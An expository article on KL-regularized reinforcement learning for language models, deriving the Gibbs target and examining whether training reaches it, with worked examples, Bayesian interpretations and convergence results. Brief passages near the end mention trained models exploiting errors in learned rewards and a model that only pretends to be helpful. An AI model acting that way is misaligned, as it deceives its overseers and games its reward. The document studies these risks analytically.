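# Whether trained language models reach the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning

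## The Gibbs target and how to tell whether a policy has reached it

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty fine-tunes a language model to produce responses that score higher under a reward, while keeping the model near its starting point. The method came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which of two texts a person prefers. Developers now also use automatic checkers that mark a mathematical answer or a program as right or wrong. Unlike most training problems in machine learning, this one has an exact mathematical solution, a probability distribution over responses called the Gibbs target. We can therefore ask how far from that distribution a given training run ended.

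### The objective

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities, so the probabilities of all complete responses also sum to one (*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019)). For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a distribution over complete responses, called a *policy* and written $\pi$. The *reward* $r(y)$ is a number attached to a complete response $y$. The penalty measures how far the policy is from a fixed model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This is often the model before fine-tuning, though *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that it need not be.

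The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average is over samples from $p$, so there are two divergences between a policy and a target. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{target})$, averages over samples from the policy, and the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{policy})$, averages over samples from the target.

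The objective subtracts from the expected reward a multiple of the policy's divergence from the reference:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\beta$ is small, even a little extra reward justifies a large departure from the reference.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The reference has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so it scores 0.7 on the objective. A policy that always gives the third response has the highest possible expected reward, 2, but its divergence from the reference is $\log(1/0.2)=1.609$, so it scores 0.391, lower than the untrained reference.

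### The exact optimum

To find the best policy, treat the probability of each response as a free variable and require only that they sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a constant that enforces the sum. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

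Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the Gibbs target, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and equals the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy. In the example, the three terms of this average are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, so $Z$ is 2.793 and the target is (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The worst response still has more than a sixth of the probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as a posterior, with the reference policy as the prior.

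A second step shows how much a policy loses by being somewhere else. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve it for the reward: $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. Put this into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Dymetman (2026) states the result in this form in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only at the target. So the best possible value is $\beta\log Z$, only the target attains it, and the optimality gap of any other policy is $\beta$ times its reverse KL to the target. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) traces these identities to work by Donsker and Varadhan from 1975.

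In the example, the optimum is $\log 2.793=1.027$. The policy that always gives the third response falls short by 0.637, which equals the reverse KL, $-\log 0.529$, as the identity predicts. The table also includes a policy that never gives the first response and gives the others in the target's proportions.

| Policy | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective | Gap | Forward KL |
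|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Gibbs target | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 | 0 |
| Never the first response | 0, 0.356, 0.644 | 1.644 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.197 | infinite |
| Always the third response | 0, 0, 1 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 | infinite |

The gap in the objective equals the reverse KL when $\beta$ is 1, but is much smaller than the reverse KL when $\beta$ is small. If $\beta$ is 0.001, a policy that scores only 0.01 below the optimum can still be 10 nats from the target. When $\beta$ is small, then, a nearly optimal score is weak evidence that the policy has reached the target.

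Real training uses many prompts, each with its own target and $Z$. The total gap is $\beta$ times the reverse KL averaged over prompts. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) states this identity.

### Three tests of arrival

The most direct test is to compute the optimality gap, which is zero only if the policy has reached the optimum and otherwise measures how far away the policy is. This requires $\beta\log Z$, where $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. The sum is trivial for three responses, but for a language model we have to estimate it.

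A different test does without $Z$. Define the *adjusted reward* of a response as

$$R_\pi(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

At the Gibbs target, the adjusted reward is the same for all responses to a prompt and equals $\beta\log Z$. This follows from the Lagrange condition above. If one response had a higher adjusted reward than another, moving a little probability towards it would raise the objective. In the example, the adjusted rewards are 0, 1 and 2 at the reference policy and 1.027 for all three responses at the target. The test needs each sampled response's reward and its probability under both models, which are usually available. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this test into a training loss that penalizes differences in adjusted reward within a group of responses to the same prompt.

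The test is unreliable when the policy doesn't cover every response. For example, the policy that never gives the first response has adjusted rewards of $1-\log(0.356/0.3)$ and $2-\log(0.644/0.2)$ for the other two, and both equal 0.830. Anyone who samples from this policy will find that the adjusted rewards are constant, although the policy is 0.197 short of the optimum. To detect the shortfall, they would have to know that the constant should be 1.027, which again requires $Z$. The policy that always gives the third response also passes, because it has only one adjusted reward to compare. Zhang and Zhang's guarantee therefore assumes that the sampling policy gives every response positive probability. When the samples come from a policy other than the trained one, their bound on the gap also grows with the largest ratio between the trained policy's probability for a response and the sampling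 policy's.

The log-odds test compares two responses at a time. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, observes that the target satisfies one equation per response, with the same unknown constant in each. Subtracting the equation for one response from that for another removes the constant:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

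Between the third and first responses of the example, the reference log odds are $\log(0.2/0.5)=-0.916$. Adding the reward difference of 2 gives 1.084, which is $\log(0.529/0.179)$. This is the adjusted-reward test applied to a pair of responses, which need not come from the policy being tested. They can be taken from the reference model or written by hand, so the test can cover responses that the trained policy rarely produces. A single failing pair proves that the policy is not the target, but proving that it is the target requires comparing every response with some fixed one. If two responses have equal reward, their odds must be the same as in the reference policy. For example, if the reference model gave two correct solutions about equally often and training made one much more common than the other, the trained policy is not the target.

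Coverage matters because the two KL divergences penalize neglected responses so differently. Suppose a policy gives the first response a probability of one in a million and otherwise keeps the target's proportions. Its reverse KL is 0.197, almost the same as when that probability was zero, and its forward KL is 2.0. At one in a trillion, the forward KL rises to about 4.5, while the reverse KL is unchanged to three decimal places. In general, a policy that drops responses holding a fraction $m$ of the target's probability, and is otherwise proportional to it, has a reverse KL of $-\log(1-m)$ and an infinite forward KL. Dropping one per cent of the target therefore adds only about 0.01 nats to the reverse KL. Because the objective penalizes the loss of rare responses so lightly, a policy can have a low gap and still lose much of the target's variety.

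Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the formulas one needs to measure each direction. In terms of the adjusted reward they are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\log Z-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R_\pi(y)],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[R_\pi(y)]-\log Z$$

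Both KL divergences require $\log Z$. The forward KL is harder to obtain because it also requires samples from the target, which nobody knows how to sample directly. Zhao and colleagues argue that the forward KL is the important one for detecting whether training has dropped whole kinds of response.

### The target one token at a time

Why should sampling from the target be hard, when its formula is one line long? The formula concerns complete responses, whereas a language model has to choose its first token before the rest exists. Let $s$ stand for the prompt and the tokens so far, and let $Z(s)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the ways in which the reference policy might continue from there. Then, as Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GIST*, write it, the probability that the target gives to a next token $a$ is

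$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{Z(sa)}{Z(s)}$$

where $sa$ is the text with the token added. The target raises a token's probability exactly when the token improves the prospects for reward, averaged over everything that may follow.

Suppose the first of the three responses is the single token A, the second is B then C, and the third is B then D. The reference policy starts with A or B with probability 0.5 each, and after B it chooses C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. Then $Z(\mathrm{A})$ is 1, and $Z(\mathrm{B})$ is $0.6\,e+0.4\,e^2=4.587$. The target starts with B with probability $0.5\times 4.587/2.793=0.821$, and then chooses D with probability $0.4\times 7.389/4.587=0.644$. The product, 0.529, is the target probability of the third response. To get even the first token right, the model must take account of what it could write after B. In a real model,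 $Z(s)$ sums over all continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length.

$Z(s)$ averages the exponential of the reward, and replacing it with the ordinary expected reward gives a different distribution. After B, the reference policy's expected reward is 1.4, but the formula uses the soft value, $\beta\log Z(\mathrm{B})$, which is 1.523. The soft value gives extra weight to good outcomes because the optimal policy makes them more likely. Zhang shows that reweighting each token by its ordinary advantage (its expected reward minus the average at that point) does not in general reproduce the target for whole responses. Here it would give (0.198, 0.285, 0.517). The discrepancy is small at $\beta=1$, but as the penalty weakens, the soft value after B approaches 2, the highest reward still reachable, while the reference policy's expected reward stays at 1.4.

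*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives a related identity for individual tokens. At the optimum, $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference on a token equals the reward received at that token plus the change in soft value. When these terms are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only those at the two ends, and the result is the response-level equation.

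### Right-or-wrong rewards and the filtered model

When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, the target multiplies the reference policy's odds of being correct by $e^{1/\beta}$. The relative probabilities among correct responses, and among incorrect ones, stay the same. Dymetman calculates that for the target to be correct 90% of the time, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the reference policy is correct 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. The same $\beta$ therefore gives a higher target success rate on an easy prompt than on a hard one.

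As $\beta$ falls to zero, the probability of an incorrect response also falls to zero, and the Gibbs target approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy conditioned on a correct response. If the rewards in the three-response example were 0, 1 and 1, the filtered model would be (0, 0.6, 0.4). One can sample from it by drawing from the reference policy until a response passes the check. Among all policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the reference, with a divergence of $-\log$ of the reference's success rate. The Gibbs target can be close to this limit even when $\beta$ is well above zero. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference policy that is correct 10% of the time, it puts about 0.04% of its probability on wrong answers.

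Even so, the filtered model cannot simply replace the Gibbs target in the tests. A standard language model gives every response a nonzero probability, but the filtered model gives wrong responses zero probability, so the reverse KL from any standard language model to the filtered model is infinite. The forward KL remains finite, and Dymetman proves that the forward KL from the filtered model to the Gibbs target goes to zero as $\beta$ does.

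### Training methods and three ways to miss

Five families of methods recur in the literature on this objective.

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the model, shifts probability towards those that did better than a learned estimate of their value, and clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to limit each step.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the learned estimate with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt.
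- Direct preference optimization (DPO) inserts the closed form of the target into a model of human preferences, where $Z$ cancels, and fits the policy to pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.
- Distributional policy gradients train the policy to reduce the forward KL from a chosen target distribution.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning generates many responses, keeps the correct or best-scoring ones, and trains the model to imitate them.

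Each of them can end away from the Gibbs target, for one of three reasons.

The code may optimize another objective. The clearest example is $\beta=0$, which several groups have reported improves performance, according to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. A penalty summed token by token equals the penalty on whole responses only if the discount factor is 1, so that later tokens count as much as earlier ones (Brown, Wells, Young and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*). Some methods also periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. Zhang and Zhang prove that $T$ rounds of this, each solved exactly, are equivalent to a single round with the penalty strength divided by $T$. Two exact rounds at $\beta=1$ would therefore take the three-response example to (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), the target for $\beta=0.5$. This run reaches the optimum of each round's objective but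 fails all three tests against the original reference and the stated $\beta$.

The policy class, which is the set of distributions that an architecture can represent, may also lack the target. Dymetman gives an example with 27 possible sequences of three tokens, in which a sequence is correct if its last token repeats its first. The trained model sees only the previous token, so it cannot use the first token when it writes the last. Exact gradient ascent at $\beta=0.1$ took this model to a policy with 97% of its probability on one sequence, made up of the same token three times. When the class lacks the target, the choice of loss can also change the resulting policy. Zhang notes that maximizing the regularized objective minimizes the reverse KL, while fitting the log-ratio equations by least squares minimizes an average squared error. The two methods can therefore lead to different policies,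 even though they would share the target as their optimum if the class contained it. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* gives typical conditions for its own squared loss to have the target as its only minimizer: the normalizer is exact, the target is in the policy class, and the data cover every response to which the target gives probability.

Finally, training may stop short of the target because it runs out of steps or samples or gets stuck. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a model that could see both earlier tokens and so could represent the target. Exact gradient ascent still collapsed towards a single sequence when it started from the reference policy with a small $\beta$. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced the collapse, so the cause was the path of training, not the objective or the architecture. A gradient near zero would not have distinguished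 the two experiments, since training can converge to the best policy in a limited class or to a poor policy in a class that contains the target.

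## KL-penalized reinforcement learning read as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior by multiplying the probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then renormalizing. The Gibbs target has the same form, with the reference policy in place of the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues argue that KL-penalized training is an approximate Bayesian update of the reference model, and that this explains why the method works. On their view, a trained model that misses the target is an incorrect posterior, even if it earns high reward.

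### The argument step by step

For the evidence, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}$, which equals 1 when the output is optimal, and give it the probability

$$p(\mathcal{O}=1\mid y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The derivation sets $\beta$ to 1 and absorbs other values into the reward. It treats the exponentiated reward as a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the reward must never be positive. Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that this requirement is mild, because if the reward has an upper bound, subtracting the maximum from every reward gives an equivalent problem.

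In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 are shifted to −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying by the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.068, 0.110 and 0.200, which sum to 0.378. Dividing by this sum gives the Gibbs target, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Statisticians call the sum, $p(\mathcal{O}=1)$, the evidence. It is the partition function $Z$ computed with the shifted rewards.

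Suppose we accept each response with this probability, and think of $\mathcal{O}$ as whether we accept it. If we draw from the reference policy until we accept a response, the accepted response follows the Gibbs target. Here we would accept 37.8% of the draws.

Training comes in with a bound. We can rewrite the evidence as an average over any policy that covers every response, and then use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

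$$\log p(\mathcal{O}=1)=\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, and it equals the training objective divided by $\beta$. It is lower than the log evidence by the reverse KL to the Gibbs target, so this is the optimality-gap identity in another notation. For the reference policy in the example, the bound is −1.3 and the log evidence is −0.973, which gives the same gap as before, 0.327. Variational inference approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution to maximize this bound. KL-penalized reinforcement learning maximizes the same bound by adjusting a language model's weights.

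The argument so far is algebra and holds for any reward with an upper bound. People can still dispute whether the Bayesian names fit and what follows from them.

### Control as inference

The construction predates its use on language models. Levine attaches an optimality variable to every step of a task and conditions on all of them being 1. The probability of a sequence of states and actions is then proportional to its chance of occurring times the exponential of its total reward. Levine credits earlier versions to Todorov (2008), Toussaint (2009), Ziebart (2010) and Kappen (2011). Their derivations differ, but they share the same framework and objective.

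Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, which reduces the KL penalty to an entropy bonus, whereas a pretrained language model already assigns higher probability to some texts than to others. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, adds that most algorithms in the older family define a target for each single action, using a value function that is still being learned, so the target moves during training. The Gibbs target for a language model covers whole responses and stays fixed. This second difference matters more here because we can ask whether training reached its target only if the target is fixed.

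### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues split the work into two problems. *Modelling* means specifying the desired distribution, such as the Gibbs target or, for a strict rule, the filtered model. *Inference* means getting samples from that distribution, either by changing the weights or by changing how the original model generates text, for example by discarding unacceptable outputs and trying again. If the policy class doesn't contain the target, or training stops early, inference has failed. A learned reward that overrates flattery is a modelling failure, and better inference would only make the outputs match the flawed target more closely. Separating the two problems also lets a developer check samples from a proposed target, using a slow sampling method, before training the model.

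They then argue that reinforcement learning without divergence minimization leads to degenerate text, while divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well. They call this a double dissociation and credit the divergence rather than the reward. They support the first claim with losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They support the second with generative distributional control, a distributional policy-gradient method that minimizes a forward KL and gets results comparable to KL-penalized training. Its objective averages over samples from the target distribution, so it cannot be rewritten as the policy's expected reward.

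The first half is less secure than it looked in 2022. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the training score at a given KL divergence but did not raise the true reward. Stopping early worked equally well. The reported gains from setting $\beta=0$ are consistent with these results. One can reply that early stopping and PPO's small steps also keep the policy near the reference, and Hubinger and colleagues count both as implicit KL regularization. But staying near the reference is a weaker condition than approaching one particular distribution, and they do not believe the convergence result carries over to these cases.

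The reward is still part of the explanation because it defines the target. Without it, the best policy is the unchanged reference model. The dissociation supports the claim that a good target must spread its probability over many responses, but it does not establish that the target must be the Gibbs distribution.

### Is the exponentiated reward a likelihood?

If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is that probability, and the Gibbs target is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Korbak and colleagues use this example. Hubinger and colleagues recommend building rewards this way, by asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of their answer.

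Changing $\beta$ breaks the correspondence. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is the probability that the text is inoffensive, raised to the tenth power, which would be right if ten independent judges had all found the text inoffensive. If the probability comes from only one classifier, the update counts the same evidence ten times. For two texts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, this multiplies the odds between them by about 357 instead of 1.8.

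A learned preference score is harder to interpret as a likelihood. In the usual preference model, the difference between two scores is the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. The scores have no natural zero, so $e^{r}$ for a single response can't be read as a probability until someone picks a constant. That choice does not affect the target distribution, but it changes the normalizer, which plays the role of the "evidence". Developers also tend to set $\beta$ by looking at how the trained model performs, whereas a likelihood is supposed to describe how the data arose. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives limited guidance on choosing such settings. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) uses the more careful term "pseudo-likelihood" and calls the result a generalized Bayes update, which uses an exponentiated utility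 in place of the probability of the data.

The word "posterior" can also mislead. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that the distribution from control as inference generally bears no close relation to the probability, given what the agent knows, that an action is the best one. In the paper's example, an agent chooses repeatedly among many actions. The first gives a reward of 1, the second gives either 2 or −2 on every try, and each of the rest gives slightly less than 1. If the agent considers both values of the second action equally likely, that action has a 50% chance of being the best. Trying it once reveals its value and loses at most 3 in reward compared with the first action. But the exponential formula uses only the action's expected reward, which is 0. With 100 actions, a uniform prior and $\beta=1$, the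 formula gives the second action a probability of about 0.4%.

In the three-response example, the target gives the third response a probability of 0.529, although we know for certain that it has the highest reward. The 0.529 is a sampling frequency, not a degree of belief. If a reward model gives two responses the same score but is much less reliable on one of them, the formula still multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms of this family do well where exploration is not the bottleneck, but they object that nothing in the formula represents what the agent has yet to learn.

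### Models that act in an environment

When a language model only writes text, each token it chooses leads to exactly one next state, the existing text plus that token. Levine shows that in this deterministic case the optimal policy is the exact posterior. When a model calls a search engine, runs code or talks to a person, it also receives text it did not choose, and the optimal policy and the posterior then differ.

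Suppose a model can answer directly for a reward of 1, or run a search that leads to a reward of 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Searching then has an expected reward of 0.9. Let $\beta$ be 1 and let the reference policy choose each option half the time. Conditioning on optimality weights the direct answer by $e=2.718$ and the search by $0.3\,e^3+0.7=6.726$, so the posterior probability of searching is 71%. The posterior also puts the chance that a search succeeds at 90%, when it is actually 30%. As Levine explains, the calculation treats the agent as if it had some control over chance outcomes, which makes it risk-seeking.

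Levine's remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the policy vary. This is still variational inference, and it yields the ordinary penalized objective. In the example, the best policy weights the search by $e^{0.9}$ and chooses it 47.5% of the time. But the lower bound now has a maximum of 0.951, below the log evidence of 1.552. No policy can close that gap, because closing it would require changing how often searches succeed. So for a model that uses tools, the optimum of KL-penalized training is not the reference distribution over whole transcripts reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Accepting or rejecting whole transcripts by their reward would sample from that reweighted distribution, in which searches succeed more often than they do in the environment.

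### Whether a spread-out target is desirable

The case against plain reward maximization assumes that collapse onto the best response is a fault. In online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that a zero-entropy policy is often the right goal in practice, since the best action is not random. If the user wants ten different answers, the critic argued, the reward should measure variety, and closeness to web text is a poor substitute. The critic still thought a KL penalty was useful for keeping the policy exploring and for making it change slowly enough that the reward model stays accurate.

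Korbak and colleagues answered that a perfect reward model is probably unrealistic, and that web text already carries human knowledge and values that the reward need not supply again. They also thought the choice depends on whether the model is meant to make decisions in the world or to represent a distribution over texts. Korbak later expanded on the first point, arguing that trained models exploit errors in learned rewards and that staying close to human text may keep their behaviour understandable to people. In the paper, Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarization one may care only about the single best output. They argue that even then, a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that methods that compare many samples often beat the single most likely output.

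This disagreement about modelling affects how much the optimality gap matters. If the penalty is there to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, any policy that scores well and stays close to the reference is good enough, and missing the Gibbs target is not a problem in itself. The exact probabilities matter only if the goal is the posterior itself.

### In-context learning and supervised fine-tuning

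Fan extends the Bayesian reading to other ways of adapting a model. In few-shot in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If the tasks come from some prior distribution, the best prediction averages over tasks, weighted by their posterior probability given the examples. The likelihood here is an ordinary one because a task could have produced the examples as data. Supervised fine-tuning on samples from a distribution minimizes the forward KL from that distribution to the model. If the samples come from the reference policy and are weighted in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, that distribution is the Gibbs target.

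The penalized objective minimizes the reverse KL, so Fan goes too far in treating PPO as an approximation to this same forward-KL fit. Fan's measurements on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, also show differences between policy-gradient updates and reward-weighted fine-tuning. When the training samples stayed close to the reference model, PPO and GRPO updates pointed in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 in all three runs. GRPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Fan attributes the difference to the level at which each method assigns credit, and states that the equivalence concerns the target and does not mean that practical algorithms reach it.

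### What depends on reaching the target

Hubinger and colleagues use the term *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* for the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a predictive model that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution. They worry that it may instead produce an agent that optimizes for reward, perhaps deceptively. If the hypothesis is true, developers can try to choose a safe condition and design a reward that selects it. If it is false, they have no reason to expect that changing the condition would stop the agent from pursuing its objective. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to ensure it if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice. Korbak distinguishes the claim that training implements conditioning in the limit from the stronger claim that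 the models people actually train are best seen as conditional models.

Even if tests showed that a trained model reached the optimum exactly, they would not fully settle the hypothesis, because they compare probabilities on prompts for which we have rewards, and the hypothesis is also about how the model generalizes. Two models could match the optimum on every training prompt and differ on other prompts. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness fits both the condition "this is a very helpful AI" and the condition "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

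They do see one sign that training misses the optimum. Fine-tuned models often settle on one high-reward way of responding and neglect others that may be equally good, which exact conditioning would not cause. They attribute this to the reverse KL's light penalty on neglected responses. But the reverse and forward KL have the same optimum, so this can explain a shortfall only if training stops before the optimum or the policy class excludes it.

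The Bayesian account also does not describe the path training takes toward the target. Korbak and colleagues admit that it does not explain why, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference throughout training. The Gibbs targets do follow such a law near the reference. As $\beta$ falls from a large value, the gain in reward is approximately $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. In the three-response example, this formula gives a gain of 0.63 at $\beta=1$, and the actual gain is 0.65. But the square-root law is poor evidence that a model in training passes through a series of posteriors, because almost any smooth path that raises the reward starts out this way. For a small step, the reward changes in proportion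 to the step and the KL divergence in proportion to its square.

Whether training reaches the optimum matters most when developers train in stages. Korbak describes alignment as a continual process in which each stage's posterior becomes the next stage's prior. If every stage reaches its target, the exponential factors multiply and the order of the stages makes no difference. Suppose a second stage at $\beta=1$ gives the first response in the example a reward of 2 and the others 0. If the first stage reached its Gibbs target exactly, that response has a probability of 0.617 under the second stage's target. If the first stage instead cut the response's probability to one in a million, a second stage that reaches its own target exactly raises it only to about seven in a million.

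## Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO: what the updates converge to

Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the model and change its weights in the direction that should raise the objective. They can reach the Gibbs target only if it is a fixed point of the update, meaning a policy that the update leaves unchanged on average. They must also reach it in a practical number of steps. Some of the changes that PPO and GRPO make to the basic method move the fixed point, while others affect only how the policy approaches it.

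### Exact gradients with one parameter per response

In the simplest case, every response has its own parameter $\theta(y)$, the policy is $\pi(y)=e^{\theta(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{\theta(y')}$ (a softmax), and we can compute the gradient exactly. Differentiating the penalized objective gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(y)}=\pi(y)\left(R_\pi(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\pi]\right)$$

where $R_\pi$ is the adjusted reward. The update raises the parameters of responses whose adjusted reward is above average and lowers the others. A softmax with finite parameters gives every response some probability, so the gradient is zero only when all the adjusted rewards are equal, which happens only at the Gibbs target. There are no false optima here, and what remains is the question of speed.

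Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, answered it for exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. Without regularization, the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ steps is at most $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training. They also proved that the $1/t$ rate cannot be improved. With an entropy bonus the rate is exponential in $t$. The KL penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus a change of reward, because

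$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\left[r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right]-\beta\log\pi(y)$$

The exponential rate therefore also holds for KL-penalized training when we treat the whole response as one choice. But the log probability of a long response can be minus several hundred, so the rewards in the square brackets may vary widely, which makes the constants in the theorem worse.

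The constants are bad because of the factor $\pi(y)$ in the gradient. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and a policy of $(2\epsilon,\ 0.5-2\epsilon,\ 0.5)$. For small $\epsilon$, the policy's expected reward is more than 0.5 below the best reward, yet the length of its gradient is at most $3\epsilon$. In another example, the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Training converges quickly from (0.05, 0.01, 0.94). From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), however, the parameter of the second-best response at first grows more than four times as fast as that of the best one, so the policy moves toward the second-best response before it converges to the best.

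A KL penalty doesn't remove this problem. If a policy gives the first response in the three-response example a probability of one in a million and keeps the other two in the target's proportions, the penalty raises the first response's adjusted reward to 13.1, against 0.83 for each of the others. But the gradient multiplies the difference by that one-in-a-million probability. With Mei and colleagues' step size of 0.4, the policy would need roughly 145,000 exact gradient steps to recover.

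Natural policy gradient methods rescale the gradient to allow for how strongly each parameter affects the distribution, which removes the factor. Cen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, analysed them for problems with many successive choices. When there is only one choice, their update with step size $\eta$ becomes

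$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi^*(y)^{\eta\beta}$$

so every step shrinks the error in the log odds between any two responses by the factor $1-\eta\beta$. With $\eta\beta=0.1$, the policy that had almost lost the first response gets within 0.1 of the target's log odds in 46 steps. In general the method needs on the order of $\frac{1}{\eta\beta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$ steps to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, so a weak penalty makes convergence slower at a given step size.

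These rates assume exact values. Cen and colleagues show that with estimated values, convergence continues at the same rate down to an error floor proportional to the error in the estimates. A small $\beta$ amplifies the effect of these errors. In the one-choice case, overestimating a response's reward by $\delta$ raises its log odds by $\delta/\beta$, so with $\beta=0.01$ an error of 0.02 multiplies the odds by 7.4.

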